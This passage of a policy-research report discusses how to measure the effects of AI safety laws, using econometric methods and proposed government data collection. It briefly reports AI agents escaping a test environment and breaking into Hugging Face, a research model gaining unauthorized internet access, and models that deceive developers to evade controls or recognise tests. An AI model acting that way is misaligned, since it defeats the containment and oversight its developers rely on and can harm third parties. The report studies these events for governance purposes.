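A requirement of 1.4 would have no effect, because the creator would earn only 2.8 by shirking. Requirements on both companies raise safety and both companies' payoffs. Without a rule, each company underinvests because it pays for its own safety work but gets half of the revenue. The rule commits both companies to do more.

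The example holds the revenue split fixed. In the full model the two companies bargain over it, and Laufer and colleagues find that backfiring still occurs across a wide range of settings. The assumption most likely to fail is that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply. New York City checked so little that a vendor there had little reason to expect employers to do the safety work, so the hiring law is a poor test of the prediction.

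A better test needs a downstream rule that is actually enforced. Researchers would compare how much vendors test for bias in tools the rule covers and in tools for uses it doesn't cover, before and after the rule. If the model is right, companies that use the tools will test more, vendors will test less, and total testing may fall. The EU offers a different check because its duties for general-purpose models already apply, while those for high-risk applications come later, so for now the rules bind mainly the models' creators. In the paper's numerical illustration, regulating the creator alone improves safety slightly, and regulating both the creator and the downstream company improves it more.

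### Promises to the White House

SB 53 requires large developers to keep their own promises, so it is relevant how well companies kept promises when nobody could fine them. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased model weights.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company met 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented testing that covered every risk the commitments named. Protection of weights scored worst, at 17%, and eleven companies got nothing for it. (The paper's results section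 gives 22.9% for this, but the company scores it lists add up to 17%.)

These figures don't measure what the commitments changed. Wang and colleagues have no scores from before July 2023, and they give a company the same credit for a practice it already had as for one it adopted because of the commitments. Companies had agreed to publish information on only one of the eight commitments, so a zero may only mean that a company published nothing about what it did. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they made no models that generate either.

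The companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring, so the two extra months probably don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. If someone had scored all the companies in mid-2023 and again in mid-2024, Apple might have served as a comparison for the year before it signed, though one company is a weak control group. The paper suggests a simpler step, which is for companies to publish a report six months after signing, partly to clarify what they did only because they had signed.

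SB 53 adds penalties for breaking promises of this kind, but they can work only if it is possible to tell when a company has broken one. Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Several measure risk relative to what competitors are doing, so the standard falls if competitors lower theirs. Companies also revise their frameworks, and Zhu's comparison of versions showed that they mostly loosen them. A developer can therefore stay in compliance by weakening its own framework.

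A fairer measure would be how often a company complied when its framework clearly required something burdensome, such as extra safeguards once a model reaches a named capability level. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about one such case. The weakness of this measure is that the company also runs the test that determines whether the requirement applies.

Researchers can also ask staff what happens inside companies, and many have. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found growing awareness of responsible AI and more professional routines, but too little training and uneven support from management. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why a safety review failed, but a much worse way to learn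 whether a law made reviews more common.

### Apps and investors under Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest large precedent for a European law that makes technology companies change how they work. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. It covers any firm that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever the firm is based, and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue.

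*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps entering fell by 47.2% in the following quarters. Apps also became less intrusive, as the law intended, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

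The fall is very large, but the comparison behind it is weak. In a response, the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control condition and probably overestimated the exits. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that a law with worldwide reach leaves few unaffected apps for comparison. The EU's AI duties have the same reach, so a study of AI releases would have the same problem.

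Their survey of 650 German app developers is more useful for studying AI regulation. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had built an app and decided not to launch it, which app store data cannot show. The true shares could be higher or lower, because developers who dislike a law may overstate the damage and those who had already left the business could not answer. Researchers could still ask AI developers the same questions about models.

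Studies of investment have better comparison groups. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared deals in European and American start-ups from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to American start-ups. Deals by European investors fell by 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. American investors also teamed up more often with European partners, usually letting them lead.

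This is difference-in-differences between two continents, and anything else that happened to European start-ups in 2018 would contaminate it. A revised version of *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* therefore adds another layer, comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't:

$$\text{effect} = (\Delta^{\text{EU}}_{\text{exposed}} - \Delta^{\text{EU}}_{\text{other}}) - (\Delta^{\text{US}}_{\text{exposed}} - \Delta^{\text{US}}_{\text{other}})$$

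Each Δ is a change from before the law to after it. In an invented example, European deals fall by 30% in exposed industries and 5% in others, and American deals fall by 8% and 3%. The estimate is (−30 + 5) − (−8 + 3) = −20 points. Subtracting the change in other European industries removes the effect of a slump across all European start-ups, and subtracting the American difference removes the effect of a worldwide loss of interest in data businesses. The actual estimate was a 19.2% relative decline in financing rounds that had American investors but no European ones. It covers a slightly different kind of deal from the earlier estimate of 20.63%, so it isn't a strict replication, but it's encouraging that the effect survived a stricter comparison. Neither estimate rules out spillover, since some American investors may have moved their money from European start-ups to American ones.

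An earlier paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found much smaller effects on investment between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterwards. Investors mostly waited for the law to apply, whereas American inventors rushed to file before their patent term changed in June 1995. A study of the EU's AI duties can't assume either pattern, so it would have to check its own data for early reactions.

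A study of AI developers could make the same layered comparison using model launches instead of deals. It would compare the most capable models, which are exposed to the EU's systemic-risk duties, with models too small for those duties, and record whether each model reached European customers within, say, a month of its American launch.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The cleanest natural experiment so far also came from the GDPR. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned in late April after OpenAI responded to them. Nobody had time to prepare for the block, and access in neighbouring countries did not change.

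Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They compared the daily activity of over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before the ban and the four after it. GitHub records the time of every action, so the data did not depend on anyone's memory or willingness to report.

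Across all users, the ban had no significant effect on output, though Italians became less likely to close an issue (a logged bug or task). Output rose among less experienced users, those with accounts from 2017 or later. About 23% of them did some productive work on an average day, and the ban raised that share by about two percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible explanation is that the early 2023 chatbot made mistakes that novices spent time fixing.

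Easter fell a week after the ban, so Kreitmeir and Raschky checked whether their results only reflected Italians working differently before the holiday. They reran the analysis as if the ban had happened a week earlier, and again as if it had happened before Easter 2022. Neither test produced the same pattern. The results also held when they dropped each comparison country in turn. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location jumped in Italy, so some people kept using ChatGPT, which would make the estimates of the ban's effect too small. Other AI assistants stayed available throughout.

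Kreitmeir and Raschky measured what users did without ChatGPT, not how OpenAI tests or releases models. Italy's ban did change OpenAI's conduct to some degree, since the company had to answer the regulator before it could return, but this is evidence from only one company and one episode. The study's estimates of user behavior could be so precise because it covered thousands of users who had no say in the ban.

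### Nineteen days without two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that, according to CSIS, barred non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a forced withdrawal of the company's two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

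This single case is good evidence on the narrow question of whether the order took the models off the market. The models were available before the order, were withdrawn directly after it, and came back nineteen days later. A slow industry trend would not produce that sequence. Nvidia's A800 chip was similarly convincing because everybody knew what the company had been selling before the rule. The order's effect may also have gone beyond its wording. If Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans as well, the likely reason is that an AI company can't easily check each user's citizenship.

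Whether the order made the models safer depends on why the government relented. If Anthropic had to add safeguards first, the episode is a case of a rule changing a product. If officials simply changed their minds, the order's only effect was that some customers lost access for nineteen days. The terms on which the models returned would show which happened. If somebody saved the models' answers to dangerous requests from before 12 June, repeating those requests on the versions released after 1 July would also show whether safeguards were added and what they were.

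The case is even weaker evidence of how other developers behave when they need clearance. A rival that postponed a launch that summer may have feared the same treatment. It may also have been taking part in the voluntary scheme, created by an executive order the same month, that lets the government examine models before release, or its model may just have been late. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the launch dates that companies had planned before 12 June, which are in internal schedules that no law yet requires them to keep.

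## Why are a dozen developers so hard to study?

Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected thousands of programmers, but laws on advanced AI mostly bind about a dozen companies, so it is hard to rule out chance as the cause of a change in their behavior. Those companies also anticipate laws, borrow practices from one another and react to the same news, which would make a law's effect hard to isolate even if there were more companies.

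### Eight revisions, 56 ways to split them

Economists usually judge whether an estimate could be chance by comparing it with its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the study. The usual formula estimates the noise in the treated units from the differences among them. With one treated unit there are no differences, so the formula puts that noise at zero and most estimates look significant. Adding untreated units does not solve this. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated data with 100 untreated units and a treatment that did nothing. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one treated unit, 35% with two and 15% with five.

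A permutation test avoids the formula by comparing the real result with the results of every other possible assignment of units to groups. Zhu's strict rates for eight framework revisions can show how it works. A strict rate is the share of a revision's changes that the company did not fully announce. The three revisions from before SB 53 applied have rates of 0.56, 0.57 and 0.75, an average of 0.63. The five later ones have rates of 0.67, 0.48, 0.67, 0.86 and 0.71, an average of 0.68, which is about five percentage points higher.

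If the date made no difference, any three of the eight could equally well have been the early ones. The number of ways to choose three is

$$\binom{8}{3} = \frac{8 \times 7 \times 6}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 56$$

The eight shares always add up to 5.27, so a lower total for the early three means a larger rise. The real early three add up to 1.88. Every other set of three with a total of 1.88 or less would have produced a rise at least as large:

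| Early three include | Sets with a total of 1.88 or less |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | 12 |
| 0.56 but not 0.48 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 |

Sixteen of the 56 sets, including the real one, show a rise at least this large, so the p-value is 16/56, or 0.29. If SB 53 had no effect, a rise of that size or more would occur more than a quarter of the time. The law's supporters would have hoped for a fall, and the p-value for a fall is 41/56, or 0.73.

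The smallest p-value this test can give is 1/56, about 0.018, and only the two most extreme sets would pass the usual 5% standard. With these eight shares, passing requires a rise of at least 14 points or a fall of at least 16. The test would probably not detect the effect of a law that made companies' accounts moderately clearer. It also treats the eight revisions as interchangeable, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind each made two of them and a company's habits persist from one revision to the next.

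### One covered developer among twelve

The problem is worse when a rule covers a single company. Suppose a law binds one developer out of twelve. In a placebo test, the researcher estimates the law's effect on that developer, then repeats the calculation for each of the others as if the law had bound that one instead. Even if the covered developer shows by far the largest change, the p-value is 1/12, or 8.3%, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level, whether the developer's testing doubled or increased a hundredfold.

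| Developers covered, out of 12 | Possible groups | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 66 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 220 | 0.5% |
| 11 | 12 | 8.3% |
| 12 | 1 | 100% |

If a law covers only one developer, a researcher would need at least 20 developers in total. The last row of the table is the most worrying for AI, because a law that covers every developer leaves no uncovered group for comparison.

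In *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, Lei and Sudijono (2024) propose a finer placebo test that leaves out two units at a time. This produces many more comparisons, so the p-value no longer moves in steps of 1/12. But with twelve developers and a 5% threshold, they can still guarantee only that the false-alarm rate is at most 8.3%. Their simulations suggest that the real rate is usually much lower, but the main one used cigarette sales in American states, so a researcher studying AI companies would have to assume that the result carries over.

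Both versions assume that every unit was equally likely to be treated. For a 1988 California tobacco law, Lei and Sudijono's test gave a p-value of 0.024, but they found that the result might no longer be significant if a state's chance of adopting such a law could be about 1.4 times higher or lower than an equal share. AI laws apply to developers based on revenue and training compute, so developers' chances of being covered are far more unequal than that.

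Another test can reach significance at the 5% level when a law covers at least six developers. The researcher estimates a separate effect for each one. If the law did nothing and the noise is symmetrical, each estimate is as likely to be positive as negative. Six estimates have 2^6 = 64 possible patterns of signs, and all six signs agree in only two of them. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/64, or 3.1%, compared with 6.3% for five developers. But the researcher still needs uncovered developers to estimate each effect.

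Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the p-values from every method whose assumptions seem reasonable. Relying on the largest p-value is safe as long as at least one of the methods is valid, but including a method with low statistical power can hide a real effect.

### Building a comparison developer

Even with a sound test, one developer rarely makes a good comparison for another. Synthetic control tackles this by building a comparison out of several. It is a weighted average of uncovered developers, with weights chosen so that the average matches the covered developer before the law. In Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, the estimated effect in period t is

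$$\hat{\tau}_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_{j \ge 2} w_j Y_{jt}$$

Y₁ is the covered developer's outcome, and the w values are the weights on the uncovered developers' outcomes. No weight can be negative, and they add up to one. The best-known application estimated how much California's tobacco law reduced smoking. It compared California with a weighted average of five states, mainly Utah, Nevada and Montana. That average had closely tracked smoking in California until the law took effect.

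An invented example for AI uses the share of releases that outsiders tested:

| Period | Covered developer | Developer A | Developer B | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Second half-year | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Third half-year | 55% | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| After the law | 72% | 54% | 66% | 60% |

Neither A nor B matches the covered developer, but their average does, and the estimated effect is 72 − 60 = 12 points.

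The synthetic control method fails when the covered developer is an extreme case. A weighted average can't be higher than its highest member, so if the covered developer had tested 80% of its releases before the law and nobody else more than 60%, no weighted average of the others could match it. AI laws single out the developers at the top. Abadie suggests matching changes instead of levels as a partial remedy, but this can make the data noisier.

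A good match also needs a long history, because a match over only two or three earlier periods may be luck. By Zhu's count, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have each published only two labelled versions of their frameworks, so each company has made one change and there is no earlier trend to match. Outcomes that companies produce more often, such as model releases and their accompanying reports, would suit the method better.

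### Counting commitments instead of companies

Zhu followed 710 commitments, but this only partly solves the problem of small numbers, because commitments from the same company are not independent evidence. Microsoft, for example, published six changelog items for 21 material changes, so one decision to be brief affected all 21.

Treating each of Zhu's changes as independent would make the evidence for a rise at the start of 2026 look stronger than it is. An ordinary test that does so gives a p-value of about 0.08, which looks close to significant. The permutation test, which counts revisions, gave 0.29.

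A standard formula shows how much information the larger count really contains:

$$\text{effective number} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here n is the total number of commitments, m is the number per company, and ρ measures how alike a company's commitments are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose twelve companies have 50 commitments each and ρ is 0.2. The 600 commitments carry about as much information as 56 independent ones. With 500 commitments each, the 6,000 would carry about as much as 60. Once a researcher has a reasonable sample from each company, collecting more from the same companies adds little information.

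A rule that covers only some of a company's models or documents avoids this problem, but only if the covered and uncovered ones change independently. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy is therefore a poor comparison for the compliance framework it wrote for SB 53. The framework's changelog for July 2026 records that Anthropic revised a threshold to match an update to the voluntary policy. Comparing the two documents would understate or overstate the law's effect, depending on which one Anthropic changes first.

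### When did developers start to respond?

Developers had reason to prepare for SB 53 long before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) recounts that Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then commissioned the expert report that SB 53 draws on. SB 1047 would have required safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, the ability to fully shut down a model, and incident reports within 72 hours. SB 53 left out the first three and allows 15 days to report most incidents.

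Early preparation makes a law look weaker than it is, as the American patent-term change showed. In an invented example, these are the shares of releases that come with a risk summary:

| | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Uncovered developers | 40% | 45% | 50% |

With December as the baseline, the estimated effect is (75 − 65) − (50 − 45) = 5 points. With June 2025 as the baseline, it is (75 − 50) − (50 − 40) = 15 points. If the covered developers spent the autumn preparing for the law, the June baseline gives the better estimate.

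One of Zhu's eight revisions is version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The company published it in September 2025, about a week before Newsom signed the bill, so it is unclear whether to count it as before or after the law.

| Baseline ends | Revisions before and after | Rise in the average share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026, when duties began | 3 and 5 | 5 points | 16/56 = 0.29 |
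| Summer 2025, before the bill's final passage | 2 and 6 | 12.5 points | 3/28 = 0.11 |
| September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | 0 and 8 | None possible | None |

Moving one revision across the line more than doubles the estimate. The last row is a bigger problem. The earliest of the eight revisions, Anthropic's from October 2024, came after California had debated and rejected the stricter bill, so none of them shows how companies revised their frameworks before state regulation was a real possibility.

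xAI shows how badly a cut-off at the effective date can mislead. It dated a new framework 30 December 2025, two days before the duties began. Of that revision's nine material changes, eight strengthened or added a commitment. The next revision, in June 2026, had 44 material changes, and 24 of them weakened, removed or relocated commitments. A study that split the data at 1 January would put the improvements before the law and the weakening after it. The December revision was most likely a response to the approaching deadline, so SB 53 would get the blame for the second revision and no credit for the first.

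Abadie advises backdating the law to a point before anyone could have reacted. This does not by itself distort a synthetic control estimate, because the method calculates a separate effect for each later period, and months in which nothing happened show an effect near zero. For AI, though, the backdating would have to reach 2024 or earlier, when many developers had no framework. It would also mix the effects of two bills. If a company prepared for SB 1047's audits and dropped the plan after the veto, it would show less outside testing in 2025 for reasons unrelated to SB 53.

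### When everyone follows the same law

An uncovered developer is a useful comparison only if the law leaves it alone. When it does not, the comparison measures

$$\text{estimate} = \text{effect on covered developers} - \text{effect on uncovered developers}$$

If a law raises outside testing by 20 points among covered developers and by 15 among others who copy them, comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of 5 points. If everyone adopts the new standard, the estimate is zero, the same as for a law that changed nothing.

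AI companies usually build one model for all markets, and their documents show some signs that they also follow one standard everywhere. SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic" risk, while European law uses "systemic" risk. xAI is an American company, but its June 2026 framework uses the European term. In the same revision, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a benchmark with a qualitative standard for accepting risk.

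Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it halved the minimum frequency to once every twelve months, and in its changelog it attributes the new schedule to "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require a yearly review, so nobody outside Microsoft can say which mattered more. The changelog is unusually good evidence that regulation changed a company's promise.

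One remedy is to leave out any comparison unit that the law may have affected. The study of California's tobacco law excluded several states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or tax rises. The same filter would remove every AI developer that sells in Europe, which is nearly all the important ones. The remaining companies, such as some Chinese developers, sell only at home and have different customers, chips and regulators.

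A researcher can also keep the affected units in the comparison group and work out which way they bias the result. Abadie describes a study that estimated what German reunification cost West Germany by comparing it with a combination of other countries, including Austria. If reunification also hurt Austria, the true cost was larger than the estimate. Similarly, if uncovered AI developers copy covered ones, the estimate is a lower bound on the law's effect. But if outside testers are scarce and covered companies hire most of them, uncovered companies may test less because of the law, and the estimate would be too large.

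Launch dates and other outcomes that a company can vary by country are easier to study than safety tests, which cover the same model everywhere.

### July and August 2026

EU enforcement began in the summer of 2026, at the same time as a serious safety incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
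| 2 August | The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |

A study that compared OpenAI's conduct before and after 2 August would find less training and more caution, and would attribute both to the EU. The break-in is a far more likely cause of the first pause, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the second pause to a different incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The Commission's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), which makes it even less plausible that fear of inspection caused a sudden change in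 conduct.

Several rules also changed on the same day. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists new duties to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label AI-generated images, and the start of enforcement against banned uses of AI. Even without the break-in, researchers could not tell which of these rules had caused a change in August.

Researchers can better separate the effects of these events by looking at outcomes that only one of them could plausibly affect. An agent breaking into another company's systems gives nobody a reason to publish a summary of training data, so the approaching fines were more likely to have led OpenAI to finish two overdue summaries in the last days of July. Tighter containment of agents during tests is a poor outcome to use, because both the break-in and the EU's safety duties would encourage it.

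Comparing OpenAI with other developers helps less. The others faced the same fines but had not had the incident, so if all the companies responded equally to the fines, subtracting the others' change from OpenAI's would remove the effect of the fines. But the others had all read about the break-in and may have tightened their own testing, in which case the subtraction would also remove part of the incident's effect.

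Looking at several legal deadlines is a better remedy. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's duties extend to older models in August 2027. If companies improve the same practice around each date, and no incident happens around the same time, chance events are a poor explanation. But the same few companies would be responding each time, and they may have already made most of the changes for earlier laws.

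Some of the response may belong to the incident and the law together. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes how Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, reacted to the break-in. He complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The total change in conduct would then be

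$$\text{change} = L + I + J$$

where L is what the law would have caused alone, I is what the incident would have caused alone, and J is the extra that came from having both. A developer that tightened its testing because the break-in had made an EU investigation more likely would belong in J. A company untouched by the incident could help to estimate L, and one outside the EU's reach could help to estimate I, but neither would show J.

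## What data would governments need to collect?

Economists could study patent law because patent offices had kept careful records for their own purposes. The American office recorded when each application arrived and when it became a patent, and researchers used those dates years later to identify which inventors stood to lose from the 1995 term change. Since 2000 the office has also published most applications, whether or not they succeed, which let Sampat and Williams compare genes with and without patents. Every patent has a number, so researchers can match it to other records. Williams notes that a paper describing one such match, between American patents and the accounts of listed companies, had almost 3,000 citations by 2016.

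An evaluator would need a table, kept by a public body, with one row for each AI model, including models that were never released. The records would have to begin before the law takes effect. AI development leaves no public record of this kind. To trace how twelve developers had changed their safety frameworks, Zhu took fourteen files from the Internet Archive's library of old web pages, and could not recover three known versions. There is also no public list of the models that developers trained but did not release.

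### One row per model

The table below lists the information each row should contain. Developers have nearly all of it, so the third column matters as much as the first.

| Field | Who else holds it | How to check it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, planned and actual | Cloud provider, if the developer rents chips | Number of chips, their speed and the training time | Bunching studies; sorting developers into covered and uncovered |
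| Start and end dates of training | Data centre operator | Chip and electricity bills | Placing a model before or after a legal date; measuring time to release |
| Tests run, for which risk, when and by whom | Outside testers | Testers' own copies of their reports | Difference-in-differences on testing |
| Test results before and after safeguards | Outside testers, for some tests | Rerunning a test on a stored copy of the model | Telling a better safeguard from a weaker model |
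| Release decision and date in each country | Everyone, for public launches | Announcements; staff reports for models held back | Launch-gap studies; any count of withheld models |
| Safety framework in force | Web archives, for some versions | A deposited copy of the file | Judging whether the company kept its promises |
| Incidents, with who found them and when | Victims, outside evaluators | Comparing their accounts with the developer's | Telling more incidents from more reporting |

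One training run can lead to several products, so the table needs a rule for what counts as a model. Patent data show how much such a rule matters. Williams cites a study that used the patent office's internal data on new applications from 1996 to 2005 and found that 55.8% led directly to a patent, or 71.2% when patents from follow-up filings are included. Researchers could calculate the second figure only because the office linked each follow-up to its original application. If each AI model's row included the ID of the model it came from, a researcher could count a family of models as one or as several and see whether the conclusion changed.

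The number should also be the same in every filing. Otherwise a researcher can't connect an incident in California's files to the test results that the same company sent to Brussels.

Governments would also need a rule for counting compute. The US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024) counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A developer who counted the pair as one would report half the compute for the same run.

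The proposed rule would also have made companies report their large computing clusters, which gives a useful check:

$$\text{share of peak speed} = \frac{\text{reported compute}}{\text{cluster speed} \times \text{training time}}$$

Suppose a company reports a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, just under SB 53's threshold, that took 60 days on a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. The cluster could have done 5.2 × 10^26 operations in that time, which implies that the run averaged 17% of peak speed. At 20%, it would have crossed the threshold. The reported figure might be accurate, since the run may have used only part of the cluster, but an inspector could ask the company why the average was so low.

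Governments need test results from both before and after the developer adds safeguards. If a finished model answers 5% of dangerous requests, its developer may have reduced the figure from 40%, or the model may have started at 6%. Only the drop from 40% would be evidence of work on safety. The table should also list the test that produced each score, and the developer should keep the test. Because models increasingly recognise tests, a later researcher may need to run an old test on a new model, or a new test on an old one.

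A framework's version number isn't enough to identify its text. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file but kept its web address or version label, so two readers could have different documents with the same name. A deposited copy solves this. A hash, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone edits the file, also works if someone has kept the original text.

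Finally, developers should not leave any question blank in the returns they file with governments. US federal agencies already publish inventories of their own AI uses, compiled from answers to a questionnaire. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) found that fewer than one in five entries for high-impact uses reported established training for the people who operate the systems. For the remaining entries, a reader can't tell whether the agency had trained nobody or had skipped the question. A developer's return should therefore distinguish between "we did not run this test", "the test does not apply" and "we decline to answer".

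Registers of algorithms in use work well for counting. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) compared the Chinese and British registers, and the entries made it possible to track registrations over time and by company. But these registers omit algorithms that developers built and then abandoned.

### Yearly figures for each company

Some effects of a law would not show up in data on individual models. For example, a company might hire more safety researchers, or move the ones it has onto paperwork. To detect such changes, governments would need each company's yearly figures for total research spending, safety spending, staff, and compute used for safety work.

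Governments should count the people who run tests separately from the people who write documents for regulators. After Japan's 1988 patent reform, companies' patent departments responded but their laboratories did not. If an AI law increases the number of people writing documents but not the number running tests, developers have probably responded in the same way.

Safety spending is the least reliable of these figures because companies can define it to suit themselves. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it more pleasant to use, so a company could count the cost as either safety or product development. Compute is a better measure because a company's computers log which team ran each job, and outsiders can estimate the maximum total from the number of chips. A company that exaggerates safety's share of that total has to report less compute for other work.

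### Models that nobody released

Governments would need data on unreleased models too, because otherwise they would miss the decisions it is most important for a safety law to change. Suppose developers finish ten models before a law takes effect. Outsiders test five, and the developers release all ten. After the law, developers finish ten more. Outsiders test eight and find serious problems in three, which the developers hold back. Data on released models alone would leave out those three.

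| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models: share tested | 5 of 10 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | +30 points |
| Released models: share tested | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | +21 points |
| Models withheld after a test | 0 | 3 | +3 |

A researcher with only public releases would underestimate the rise in testing by nine points and miss the three withheld models entirely.

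Governments would also need records of companies' training plans. If a company planned to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and then reduced that to 9 × 10^25, only a record from before the reduction could show the change.

### Small developers and earlier years

Only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list were above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. A government that collected data only on models above the threshold could not have compared them with models below it or counted the developers there. Collecting data from a tenth of the threshold upward would have covered all 33 models.

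Smaller developers would have to answer the same, identically worded questions as large ones. Different forms would make the two groups' answers as hard to compare as the Foundation Model Transparency Index's scores from before and after its indicators changed.

A reporting floor is itself a threshold, and a developer might train just below it to avoid reporting. Setting the floor far from the legal threshold makes it easier to distinguish this effect from the effect of the legal threshold, and a short form for small developers gives them little reason to avoid reporting.

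Governments also need records from before companies began preparing for a regulation. A government that starts late can still collect them, because training logs, chip bills and saved test results are dated. Companies' later explanations are less trustworthy, because a company asked in 2027 why it delayed a model in 2024 may not remember, or may prefer to give a reason that looks good now.

The US government may already hold the best baseline for measuring how AI laws change what developers do. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing the most capable models, or planning to. The survey asked for the kind of information that President Biden's executive order required, such as safety test results. This was before the EU adopted its AI Act and before California's governor vetoed SB 1047 that September. If the department has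 kept the answers, they describe what developers did before most AI laws, but no researcher outside government has been able to use them.

### California's files

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to collect reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the form to identify the model, the amount of compute that went into it, or the framework that applied.

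Few incidents will qualify. Three of the four categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour. Even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside a cybersecurity test, may not meet that definition.

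The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are more promising because they cover unreleased models. But companies can propose different schedules and the law sets no format, so their summaries may be hard to compare. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

According to National Law Review, the state must start publishing anonymised yearly summaries of incidents by January 2027, along with a separate report on what whistleblowers have told the attorney general. The public will therefore see yearly totals, but none from before the law. A rise from two incidents to six could mean that models became more dangerous, that more companies crossed the threshold, or that companies became better at reporting. Knowing who found each incident would help explain the rise. If victims and outside researchers together found one incident each year while developers' own reports rose from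 one to five, better reporting would be the likely explanation.

### The EU AI Office's files

The EU's files come closest to the proposed table. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's training compute, training time and testing, and to give the file to the AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. Zhu notes that those who signed the code of practice have to send the office each update of their safety framework, so the office probably has the best archive of frameworks.

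The documentation that the EU AI Act requires has gaps in coverage and access. The requirement applies to models on the European market, so a model that a company abandoned, or used only in its American offices, most likely left no file. The files start in August 2025 at the earliest, when the requirement took effect. The Act also has no procedure for letting researchers see the files, although another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms.

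### The American rule that never arrived

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had several features an evaluator would want. Companies would have notified the department every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months. A run planned for September would have appeared in both the April and July notices, so the notices would have shown any delay or cancellation between them. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions about test results, safeguards and security.

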